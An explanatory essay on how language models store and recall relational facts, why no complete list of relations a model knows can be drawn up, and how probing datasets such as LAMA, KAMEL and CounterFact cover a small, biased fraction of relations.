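# Mapping the Relations Language Models Know: Why No Complete Map Exists and Why Probing Datasets Cover a Biased Fraction

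## What it means for a language model to know a relation

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word that might come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its replies by repeating this step one word at a time. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The model learns facts this way, without anyone entering them, because they help it predict the text. For example, a model that continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" has learned something about a jazz musician.

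Researchers can write much of this knowledge down as relations. A relation is a type of link between two things. The recurring example in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) is *plays the instrument*, which links a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an object, trumpet. The subject, relation and object, written in that order, form a triple: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Each triple is one fact, and any number of facts can share a relation. Carol Jantsch plays the tuba, for example, which gives a second triple with the same relation.

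Not all relations are encyclopedic. Hernandez and colleagues also include those that link an adjective to its opposite, a fruit to its colour, and an occupation to the gender people associate with it. Machine translation research already used the triple format in the 1950s, but the format does not fit everything. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) represented each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia as a proposition about two entities rather than a triple, because some of the facts involved several relations at once or relations that depended on context. Even a perfect map of relations would therefore leave out some of what a model has learned.

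### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of repeated stages. One example is GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters that is used in much of the research on relations. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. At this point the vector for "Davis" is the same whether the text is about Miles Davis or Bette Davis.

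The vectors now pass through the stages, or layers, of which GPT-J has 28. Each layer adds two updates to each vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens in the prompt, so that "Davis" can take account of "Miles". The other comes from a small network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) that works on each token's vector separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as a plain sum, in which the vector that leaves a layer is the one that entered it plus the two updates:

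$$v_{\text{out}} = v_{\text{in}} + a + m$$

where $a$ is the attention update and $m$ the MLP update. The outgoing vector is the token's hidden representation at that layer. "Hidden" only means that it is neither the input nor the output; anyone who has the model's files can print it. After the last layer, the program converts the vector at the end of the prompt, the one for "the", into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If all goes well, "trumpet" or its first piece comes out on top.

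Geva and colleagues tested where a fact like the one about Miles Davis enters the computation. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-J completed correctly, and as many for the smaller GPT-2, and blocked the final position from drawing on chosen earlier words over a few layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%. Blocking access to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect came at earlier layers.

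From this and further experiments they built a three-step account. Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token (for Miles Davis, presumably his birthplace and profession as well as his instrument). Information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's representation, a pattern they observed in about 70% of predictions. The evidence comes from two fairly old models, and only from prompts the models got right. Still, the account explains why nobody can read a list of relations directly from a model's files. The relation appears as an operation the model performs on a subject when the prompt requires it, rather than as a table with a column headed *plays the instrument*.

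### Stated, readable, used

"The model knows this relation" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

In the plainest sense, a model knows a relation if it states the fact when asked. Checking this requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the only test outsiders can run on the strongest commercial models, but the result depends on how the question is asked. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The direction of the question also matters. A model may correctly name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band when given the club.

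The same model can pass or fail on the same fact depending on how strict the test is. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model usually got it right in at least one of two prompts that reproduced the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing answer. They counted it as known only if the model usually got it right in each of four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. The study judged even encoding from the models' outputs and did not examine their internals.

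A fact can also be readable from a model's hidden representations, whatever the model outputs. To test this, a researcher applies a fixed calculation to the subject's vector and checks whether the result gives the object. Hernandez and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to make GPT-J answer wrongly, such as one that states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then leaves a third statement unfinished. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, while a linear formula applied to the subject's hidden representation ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

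In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a gap between what models encode internally and what they output, even without prompts meant to mislead them. They trained a classifier on the hidden representations of three models to tell right answers from wrong ones, and tested it on about 1,700 questions covering four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). The classifier ranked answers better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

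Calderon and colleagues suspect that the right prompt would bring out such hidden facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a single wording for each question, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

A model can also state facts that researchers fail to read from its internal representations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced its answers more than 6% of the time. A more complicated calculation might have worked, since "not readable" always means not readable by the methods someone has tried. It is also still unclear which internal representations support a faithful linear reading of relations, according to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026).

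Finally, a model may not use the information that a researcher can decode from it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that decoding alone is only correlational. It shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model could be producing its answers in some other way. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the vectors and observing the effect on its answers. Hernandez and colleagues used their formula in reverse to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens. They then put the altered vector into the model and continued the computation. If the model answers "guitar", it was relying on that part of the representation. Information that can influence an answer may also be hard to decode. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*,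 steered models to correct answers that a standard decoding method failed to find at any intermediate layer.

All of these tests apply to single facts, so we also have to decide what share of a relation's facts a model must know to count as knowing the relation. The 69 chief executives come from a list of 298 companies, which could mean that GPT-J knows the relation *company CEO* or only that it knows some famous chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues counted a relation as having a robust linear formula when the formula worked for most of the subjects they tested. That threshold is reasonable, but the same model would get credit for more relations under a lower one.

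### Whether "know" is the right word

Many philosophers would object to saying that a language model "knows" a relation. Fierro and colleagues collected five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what a language model would have to do to meet each one. One definition requires a true belief that is consistent with everything else believed, and another requires a true belief with a justification. A third treats knowledge as basic, with no simpler ingredients. A fourth defines it as true belief that comes from aiming at the truth. The most pragmatic requires belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters.

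Whether a model counts as knowing a relation depends on the standard chosen. When asked about platypuses, Llama 3 answered that they are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals by the strict consistency standard. It does by the justification standard, because it could produce a sound step-by-step explanation, and by the pragmatic standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time.

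Their survey asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things at present. Of the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists answered no and 34% yes. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that saying language models know things treats them as agents when they are only models. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict what they will do, at least in the decision problems it tested. These positions may be compatible, since a description can predict well without being literally true.

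Researchers can map relations without settling the dispute over what counts as knowing, as long as they say which test they ran. In the loose sense needed here, a model knows the relation *plays the instrument* if it states the right instrument for a fair share of musicians, or if someone can read the instrument from its representations. Whether the model uses those representations is a separate question. Meeting either criterion does not show that the model has beliefs or understanding.

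### The claim that a map is infeasible

Listing all the relations a language model knows in this sense is not currently feasible, according to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). The paper extends the linear formulas of Hernandez and colleagues from single relations to whole collections. Its limitations section says that "the true space of relations among entities in human knowledge is vast" and calls the paper's dataset "only a small and biased subset of it". It adds that, for language models, "systematically mapping the relations they implicitly contain would be currently infeasible", and describes the work as a partial exploration.

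This modest admission contains four claims, none of them quantified. Each could be wrong while the others are right, so they need to be tested separately.

The claim that the space of relations is vast is about human knowledge, and it depends on what counts as a separate relation. Christ and colleagues also built a dataset of arithmetic in which *number plus 6* and *number plus 7* are two different relations. They included 50 of these but could have added any number more. If every such variant counts, the space is trivially infinite. Treating them all as one relation, addition, avoids this, but then someone has to decide which other families of relations to merge.

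There is no agreed total number of relations, so we can't calculate what percentage the sample covers. The sample seems clearly small, since its main collection of everyday relations has 79 entries, but we can only compare it with other lists, which are also incomplete.

Bias is a separate matter from size. A random draw of 79 relations would be small without being skewed, and one could cautiously generalise from it. Christ and colleagues did not draw at random. They took over 47 relations that other researchers had picked by hand and added new ones chosen so that many would overlap in meaning, for instance by all having a country as the object. That suited their experiment, which asked whether formulas for different relations are interchangeable, but it makes the collection a poor guide to relations in general. (The word has a second use in this literature. Seven of the 47 relations carry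 the label "bias" because they concern stereotypes, such as the gender of an occupation, and that has nothing to do with whether the sample is representative.)

The infeasibility claim is about what models contain, which may differ from what humans know. A model may lack relations that any specialist could name, and it may have picked up regularities that nobody has named. The claim also concerns methods as of October 2025, and its truth may depend on which kind of knowing the map is supposed to record. To read a relation from the internals by the linear method, someone must think of the relation and collect examples of it, and checking that the model uses the representation also requires an intervention. Questioning a model takes far less effort, and researchers have already done it automatically on a very large scale. It might therefore be feasible to map what a model states but not what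 its representations contain.

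## Why relations cannot simply be listed

A map of relations needs a rule for which relations to include, whether it covers those expressed in a model's outputs or those contained in its representations. This rule is hard to write even for ten cities and ten countries, for reasons that have little to do with language models.

### Which sets of pairs count

In mathematics, a relation between two groups of things is any set of pairs. The relation *is a city in* is the set that contains (Lyon, France), (Osaka, Japan) and so on. Ten cities and ten countries give 100 possible pairs. Each pair can be in the set or out of it, so the number of possible relations is

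$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

Almost all of these are meaningless. One, for example, contains only the pairs (Lyon, Japan), (Osaka, Peru) and (Osaka, France). Sensible restrictions still leave a great many relations. If each city must go with exactly one country, $10^{10}$ (ten billion) remain. If no two cities may share a country either, as with capitals, $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ remain. At most one of these is the relation *is the capital of*, and nothing in the mathematical definition distinguishes it from the others as the one to prefer.

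The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He accepted that there is a property for every class of things, however miscellaneous, and a relation for every set of pairs, but he counted only a small minority of these as natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and laws of nature involve natural properties and relations rather than arbitrary ones. Lewis also used the distinction to explain how words can have definite meanings. All the sums a person has done fit addition, but they also fit a deviant rule that gives the same answers for those sums but different answers for others. Part of Lewis's answer was that addition is more natural, which makes it the better candidate for what the person means.

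Lists of example pairs raise the same difficulty. A list of fifty musicians and their instruments fits the relation *plays the instrument*, but it fits equally well a relation that gives the same instruments for those fifty and assigns everyone else the trombone. Readers will pick the first relation without thinking, even though the list doesn't single it out.

Naturalness, however, is hard to turn into a rule for which relations a map should include. On Lewis's view it comes in degrees, and the clearest cases are from physics, such as mass and charge. A city's status as a capital depends on laws and conventions. Most relations that researchers want to study in language models would therefore rank low, with no obvious cutoff for inclusion.

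A more practical rule is to keep every relation that has a common name. This removes the junk, but it makes the map depend on vocabulary. Latin had one word for a mother's brother and another for a father's brother, while English calls both uncles. English speakers understand the difference, so presumably they don't lack a relation that Latin speakers had. The rule also excludes regularities without a name, which may be the most interesting thing a map could show.

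Another option is to keep only the relations that support generalisation, meaning that someone who has seen some of the pairs can do better than chance on new ones. This test correctly excludes random sets of pairs, but it admits *number plus 6* and the same relation for every other number one could add. It also admits *has the same number of letters as*, which few people would want on a map. Some of the most ordinary relations do poorly on the test. Someone who has learned nine capitals knows what kind of place to look for, but still has to memorise that Australia's is Canberra.

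One could instead keep only the relations that the model uses. This rule fits the purpose best, because the list would then describe the model rather than human language or taste. But it can't produce a list in advance, because a researcher who tests for use by altering a representation must already have a particular relation in mind to know what to alter. The list would also differ between models and depend on how large an effect counts as use.

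### When two relations are the same

Even with a perfect rule for excluding junk, anyone listing relations would still have to decide how finely to divide the rest. *City in country* and *landmark in country* share almost no pairs, since one contains (Lyon, France) and the other (Eiffel Tower, France). But in meaning they look like a single relation, *is located in*, applied to two kinds of subject. If a different kind of subject makes a different relation, then *castle in country*, *bridge in country* and *suspension bridge in country* are all separate relations too. If it doesn't, there seems to be no reason to treat countries separately from other containers, and every case of one thing being inside another belongs to the same relation.

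Wikidata is a knowledge base (a structured store of triples) that volunteers edit. It calls relations "properties" and uses a single property, "country", for both cities and landmarks. This is convenient for a database, but a map of a model that copied this grouping would assume too much, because the model might handle cities and landmarks differently.

Comparing sets of pairs can also make two different relations look identical. For most countries, the capital is also the seat of government. The Netherlands is an exception, with its capital in Amsterdam and its government in The Hague. A list of examples that omits such countries contains the same pairs for both relations. Lewis avoided this problem by counting merely possible cases along with actual ones, so two relations differ if some possible pair stands in one but not the other. Datasets contain only actual cases, so their builders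 have to find the exceptions to tell such relations apart.

Names are no more reliable. A list of Wikidata properties on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, gives alternative names for the property "child", including "offspring", "has kids", "has daughter", "parent of" and "descendants". Some of these are true synonyms, but "has daughter" is narrower than "child", and "descendants" is wider because it includes grandchildren. This looseness does no harm if the names are there to help people find the right property. But someone who counted each name as a relation would get a much higher total than someone who counted the property once, and neither would count "descendants" correctly.

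Direction also makes relations hard to list. "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has mother Alice" state the same fact. A map of facts needs only one of them, but a map of models' abilities may need both, because models sometimes answer a question correctly in one direction and fail in the other.

Christ and colleagues instead test whether the formula for one relation also works for another. This replaces intuition with a measurement, but the result could still vary with the model and with the score that counts as working. Two relations with different meanings might also pass the test simply because their answers tend to coincide.

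### Chains

Suppose, all the same, that everyone agreed on a list of 100 basic relations. Relations can be chained, so that the object of one becomes the subject of the next. *Is the capital of* leads from Paris to France, and *has the currency* leads from France to the euro. Together they make a new relation between a city and a currency. The number of chains of up to three steps is

$$100 + 100^2 + 100^3 = 1{,}010{,}100$$

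Most of these chains make no sense because the types do not match. For example, *plays the instrument* can lead to a trumpet, which has no currency. If each relation could sensibly be followed by, say, ten of the hundred, that would leave $100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}100$ chains, still 111 times as many as the relations in the original list.

The first calculation also omits chains that follow a relation backwards. For example, a person can be linked to a sibling by following the parent relation to a parent, then backwards to another child. Allowing each of the 100 relations to run in both directions gives 200 possible steps and 8,040,200 chains before type restrictions. Some of these chains only return to their starting point, such as the one from a country to its capital and back.

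A map could leave out chains of relations that can be rebuilt from basic ones, but it is unclear which relations are basic. *Grandmother* has its own name, though it is a chain of two steps, and many texts mention grandmothers without naming the parent in between. A model could easily have learned some of these facts directly. Nobody would list the chain *is a book by an author born in a country with the currency*, even though it makes an answerable question, and a model that answers it may know only the three links. To decide whether a chain deserves its own entry, a researcher would have to find out whether the model has stored it or works it out each time.

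### Facts that do not fit a triple

So far every fact has had exactly two participants and has been simply true or false. Many are not like that. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use the example of the actor George C. Scott, who was married to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 until they divorced in 1965. The triple (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) omits both dates and the reason the marriage ended. Wikidata keeps such details as qualifiers, which are further pairs of a property and a value attached to the triple. Falquet and Aljalbout write a full statement as

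$$(s, p, v)[q_1 : v_1, \dots, q_n : v_n]$$

where $s$, $p$ and $v$ are the subject, relation and object, and each $q_i : v_i$ is a qualifier with its value.

In the copy of Wikidata from 1 January 2025, about 332 million of 1.62 billion statements (20%) had at least one qualifier. How much a bare triple loses depends on the qualifier. Falquet and Aljalbout sorted the 300 most important ones by what they do. Some only add information, and the statement remains true without them. Others restrict where or when the statement holds, such as when a web address is IBM's official website only for Germany. Others express uncertainty or form part of a structured value, and removing them changes the meaning. The 20% therefore does not measure how many triples would mislead, because some of those statements would remain true without their qualifiers, and some of the other 80% may lack a date that they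 need.

In astronomy, for example, a star's apparent brightness depends on the filter used to measure it, and over 33 million statements about the brightness of stars specify a filter. Each of these statements relates a star, a filter and a measured value. Choosing one thing from each of three groups of ten gives 1,000 possible combinations, compared with 100 for two groups, so the number of possible relations rises from $2^{100}$ to $2^{1000}$.

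Such facts can be written as triples by treating the marriage as a thing in its own right and attaching everything to it: this marriage has the partner Scott, the partner Dewhurst, the start 1960, and so on. Falquet and Aljalbout note that such workarounds make the data more complex. The workarounds also change the number of relations, because what most people would call one relation, *was married to*, becomes several. Dates make the number ambiguous even without a workaround. *Is the head of government of* links different pairs in different years, so it could be counted as one relation with a place for the date or as a new relation each year.

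Some relations hold by degree. *A RELENTLESS Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities* (Ushio, Camacho Collados and Schockaert, 2023) covers five of them: *competitor or rival of*, *friend or ally of*, *influenced by*, *known for* and *similar to*. Microsoft is known for Windows and Apple is known for MacOS, but Microsoft is the better example because people associate Apple more with the iPhone. Such pairs are easy to rank, but it is hard to say where *known for* stops being true. New Zealand and sheep ranked in the middle, as did Nikola Tesla and robotics.

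To build that ranking, seven annotators from a university first proposed 573 pairs, including clear examples, borderline examples and near misses. Each annotator then scored every pair from 1 (clearly does not hold) to 5 (clearly holds), and reconsidered scores that were far from the others'. They still did not fully agree. The average correlation between one annotator's ranking and the average of the other six was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection. On *influenced by* it was about 0.7. The best language models of 2023 reached about 0.6. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but better models cannot remove the disagreement among people.

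Ushio and colleagues note that knowledge bases usually leave out relations like these, partly because they are subjective and partly because no one could list all the pairs. A dataset builder can include them by choosing a cutoff, such as an average score of 4, but each cutoff produces a different set of pairs, so one graded relation becomes many yes-or-no relations. The problem extends well beyond the benchmark's five relations. The 2012 dataset that inspired the benchmark contains ranked examples of dozens of relations between ordinary concepts, including the relation of part to whole.

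### Relations worked out on request

The relations discussed so far exist before anyone questions a model, but a user can also define a new one in a prompt. Suppose a prompt states that one country *glims* another if it has a larger area but fewer people, and then asks whether Canada glims Germany. A capable chatbot can correctly answer yes even though the word was not in its training data, because it can apply the definition to the two countries' areas and populations. A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a finite number of relations. But it can compute any relation whose definition it can follow, and no list of those relations could be complete.

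Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested a related ability in 11 open models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of age or height, and networks of genes that activate or repress one another. Each prompt stated two relationships among three things, for example that Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol. It asked about a relationship that followed from them, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The models received no worked examples or special training.

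In most settings, models above roughly 10 billion parameters answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on anything they had read about particular people. This falls short of the *glims* case because only the names and facts were new. The relations were expressed in ordinary English that the models knew from training. The experiment shows that models can apply familiar relations to things they have never encountered and derive links that the prompt does not state.

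The researchers also investigated how the models represented the information. They recorded a model's hidden representations for two prompts, spliced them together and asked questions about the result. In one test, the first prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the second described the same family structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. If Eve's vectors had contained the fact that her mother was Daisy, the model should have named Daisy as her mother, but it named Alice. It also answered that Carol was Eve's daughter, as if Eve had taken over Beth's whole position in the family.

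Qin and colleagues conclude that the models represent the structure of the relationships separately from the names, and that the two combine by simple addition:

$$\mathbf{a}(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{sym}}(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(n, s)$ is the set of vectors for name $n$ in position $s$, the first term on the right depends only on the name, and the second only on the position. To check this, they calculated the difference between two positions using one set of names, then applied it to another set. The models then mostly answered as if two of the people had changed places.

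A model could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother while it reads the prompt, or it could store the two mother–daughter links and combine them only when a question requires it. The researchers ran another test to find out which. They kept the beginning of the prompt in which Alice has daughter Beth, but took the vectors for the end, "has daughter Carol", from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother. If the model had already combined the links, those vectors would have carried over the wrong relationship between Alice and Carol. In most cases the answers still matched the first prompt, so the model had apparently stored the links separately. The researchers could not fully explain the exceptions, which were especially common among the family trees.

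A list of the relations such a model has stored after reading the prompt would therefore contain *has daughter* twice and usually not *grandmother*, even though the model can answer questions about grandmothers. It is less clear whether the same is true of facts learned in training. Work by Geva and colleagues suggests that models add many attributes of a well-known subject to its representation before they process any question about it, and these could include who the subject's grandmother is.

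In a final experiment with the same prompts, the researchers changed a model's answer about a relation without changing its answer about the reverse. After they edited a small number of stored vectors, the model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, which is inconsistent. When the questions asked for yes or no instead of a name, a suitable edit did change both directions at once, so the result depends on the form of the question.

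### Closed lists and open ones

No principle produces the list, so people who need a list have to adopt a procedure, such as letting a community decide. According to Dublin Core's *Wikidata*, an overview from an organisation that maintains metadata standards, anyone can edit Wikidata, but a proposed property must pass a formal community review before it is created. The resulting inventory is closed, meaning that at any given time a relation is either on the list or not.

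The size of the inventory depends heavily on what one counts. Wikidata's *Identifiers* page gave a total of 12,057 properties on 1 August 2024, grouped by the type of value each takes.

| Type of value | Properties | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External identifier | 8,946 | 74% | IMDb ID |
| Another Wikidata item | 1,661 | 14% | World Heritage criteria |
| Quantity | 658 | 5% | population |
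| Plain text | 345 | 3% | IATA airport code |
| Everything else (dates, web addresses, images and so on) | 447 | 4% | first flight |

An external identifier is the code or number that another database uses for the same thing, such as a film's ID in the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (2025) explains that these codes tie an item to an authoritative source and help to clarify what it refers to; well-known items are likely to have tens of them. Formally, they are relations like any other, since a film, the property "IMDb ID" and a code make a triple. A language model may have memorised the codes of some famous films. But few people who ask what relations a model knows have catalogue numbers in mind, and excluding external identifiers leaves 3,111 properties. The true figure is slightly lower, because these still include some codes stored as plain text,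 such as those for airports, and a few sandbox entries for testing the software. Counting only relations between two things that each have their own Wikidata entry leaves 1,661.

That is the most useful of these numbers for comparison with lists like the one by Christ and colleagues, but it reflects what volunteers wanted to record and could agree on. Nobody designed it to survey human knowledge, let alone what a language model contains.

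The opposite procedure, called open information extraction, takes relations from text instead of a predefined list. *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction* (Fader, Soderland and Etzioni, 2011) presents a well-known example, a program called ReVerb. ReVerb searches a sentence for a phrase that starts with a verb and fits a simple grammatical pattern, such as a verb alone, a verb and a preposition, or a verb and a preposition with a few words between them. It takes the nearest suitable noun phrases on either side as subject and object. From "Faust made a deal with the devil" it extracts (Faust, made a deal with, the devil).

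Taken literally, this would include phrases so specific that they occur only once. Fader and colleagues therefore kept only phrases that appeared with at least 20 different subject-object pairs in a collection of 500 million web sentences. This threshold is a crude, mechanical version of the rule that a relation should apply to more than a handful of cases. About 1.7 million phrases passed, roughly a thousand times the number of Wikidata properties that link one item to another.

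ReVerb's phrases do not correspond one-to-one with relations, so the thousandfold difference does not mean that Wikidata misses 99.9% of all relations. Many phrases are different wordings of the same thing, such as "was born in" and "is a native of", and one phrase can cover several relations, as when a person is born in a city, in a year or in poverty. Turning the phrases into a list of relations would require merging the synonyms, a step known as canonicalization, and splitting the ambiguous phrases. Even the two wordings above are only close enough to merge for most purposes, since a person can be born in a country and never count as a native of it. The same problems arise when language models are questioned automatically and are free to name relations in their own words.

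## What the probing datasets contain and leave out

Most researchers who test which relations a language model knows use a probing dataset, a prepared list of relations with example pairs for each. The best-known datasets contain between 34 and 234 relations, and several reuse one another's examples.

### The main datasets

Two of the lists come from older research on word meaning. SemEval-2012 Task 2 tests how well a program can tell good examples of a relation from poor ones. This dataset of ranked examples inspired Ushio and colleagues' benchmark of graded relations. According to *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026), the SemEval dataset has 79 relations in 10 types, such as category membership and cause and effect, with only 20 to 30 word pairs per relation. Christ and colleagues' main collection also has 79 relations, by coincidence.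 Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) in 2016 to test whether programs could complete analogies such as "cat is to cats as dog is to". Half of its 40 relations concern the forms of words, and half concern meanings and encyclopedic facts.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the first widely used list of relations for testing language models. The study tested whether a model could do the work of a knowledge base. The researchers turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model's first choice for the blank was right. The part of LAMA that later researchers used most has 41 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each, taken from T-REx, a collection that matches Wikidata triples to sentences in Wikipedia. LAMA also has three relations about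 births and deaths, 16 commonsense relations from a knowledge base called ConceptNet, and 305 reworded questions from a reading test. The best model in the study was BERT-large, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. It got 32.3% of the T-REx facts right.

Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, offered a broader and harder test for models that continue text. It has 234 Wikidata relations, with 200 test questions for each, and it allows long answers and several answers to one question. The recent models of the time scored up to 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. (The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.)

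*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact to test whether a single fact inside a model can be changed without disturbing others. Each of the 21,919 records therefore pairs a true fact with a false replacement, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The average of 645 records per relation implies 34 relations.

Hernandez and colleagues took 20 of their 26 factual relations from CounterFact and the other six from Wikidata. They wrote the remaining 21 relations in their dataset themselves.

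| Dataset | Year | Relations | Main source of examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2012 Task 2 | 2012 | 79 | people's suggestions and ratings | ranking examples of a relation |
| BATS | 2016 | 40 | dictionaries and encyclopedic lists | completing analogies |
| LAMA (T-REx part) | 2019 | 41 | Wikidata | measuring factual knowledge |
| KAMEL | 2022 | 234 | Wikidata | measuring factual knowledge |
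| CounterFact | 2022 | 34 | ParaRel and Wikidata | testing edits to facts |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 2023 | 47 | CounterFact, Wikidata, the authors | studying how models decode relations |

CounterFact's facts come from ParaRel, a 2021 collection of reworded templates, and ParaRel's facts come from the T-REx part of LAMA. A peculiarity of LAMA can therefore appear in studies that never mention LAMA.

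Researchers still use the old lists, including on kinds of model that did not exist when the lists were compiled. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies both CounterFact and the 47 relations to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) uses 12 of the 47 relations to compare how two models acquire knowledge during training. Kang and colleagues used all 79 SemEval relations and 39 from three other sources to build vectors that steer a model towards a given relation. These 118 entries contain fewer than 118 distinct relations, since *opposite* appears in three of the four sources.

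### What the filters remove

Every dataset reflects choices about which relations and examples to keep. Most had a sensible reason, but each removes a particular kind of knowledge.

The knowledge base is the first filter, because LAMA and KAMEL contain only facts that someone entered in Wikidata and a program matched to text in Wikipedia. T-REx has 371 relations with such facts, of which Petroni and colleagues used 41, or 11%. Kalo and Fichtel matched Wikidata to the whole of English Wikipedia with a newer tool and found 1,493 relations, of which they kept 234, or 16%. The relations they removed by hand included those for Wikidata's housekeeping, those they considered too general, and those that are hard to interpret without qualifiers. By removing the last group, they deliberately excluded many of the facts that do not fit a bare triple.

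A model may also know things that no knowledge base records. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, had substantial knowledge about art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge bases do not cover. Wikidata is also missing facts for the relations it does include. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata, with 90% of them correct. A test that takes its answers from Wikidata could not have counted any of these facts as correct.

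Many datasets also assume one correct answer per subject, which works for capitals but not for neighbouring countries. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, point out that if LAMA's recorded answer to "Germany shares a border with ___" is Poland, a model that answers Denmark gets no credit. Petroni and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by ignoring any other correct answers in their data when they ranked the model's choices, but that doesn't help when correct answers are missing from the data. For "Birds have ___", the recorded answer was feathers, and BERT-large's first choice, wings, counted as a mistake. Models therefore appear to know relations with several correct answers less well than they do, and dataset builders have a reason to leave those relations out.

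A third filter limits answers to a single token. Petroni and colleagues adopted it because longer answers require extra settings, such as how to compare a short answer with a long one, that could obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They left out two relations from one of their sources because most of the objects were too long. But models split words differently. One version of BERT treats "Togo" as a single token and another splits it in two. Wiland and colleagues calculated that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits the names of 88% of 194 UN member states. For the base version of RoBERTa, the single-token rule would discard 63% of LAMA's examples on average, and every example of the relation between musicians and their instruments.

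Petroni and colleagues had to restrict answers to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared in order to compare the models fairly. These tokens are mostly common words, so the answers to LAMA's geographical questions are often countries or large cities, and villages are missing, as Kalo and Fichtel observe. Hernandez and colleagues allow longer answers but check only the first token, so a model can get credit for the right first name with the wrong surname.

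The single-token rule favours famous objects, but subjects drawn at random from Wikidata include many obscure ones. LAMA's questions about continents include Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both near Antarctica, which few texts outside an encyclopedia are likely to mention. Wiland and colleagues corrected this in their own dataset by excluding anything whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, so their scores describe what models know about well-known things. The filter also shortened the list of relations, because 18 no longer had enough examples to give a balanced set of answers. Relations that hold mainly between obscure things, such as a gene and the protein it encodes, are presumably the most likely to disappear this way.

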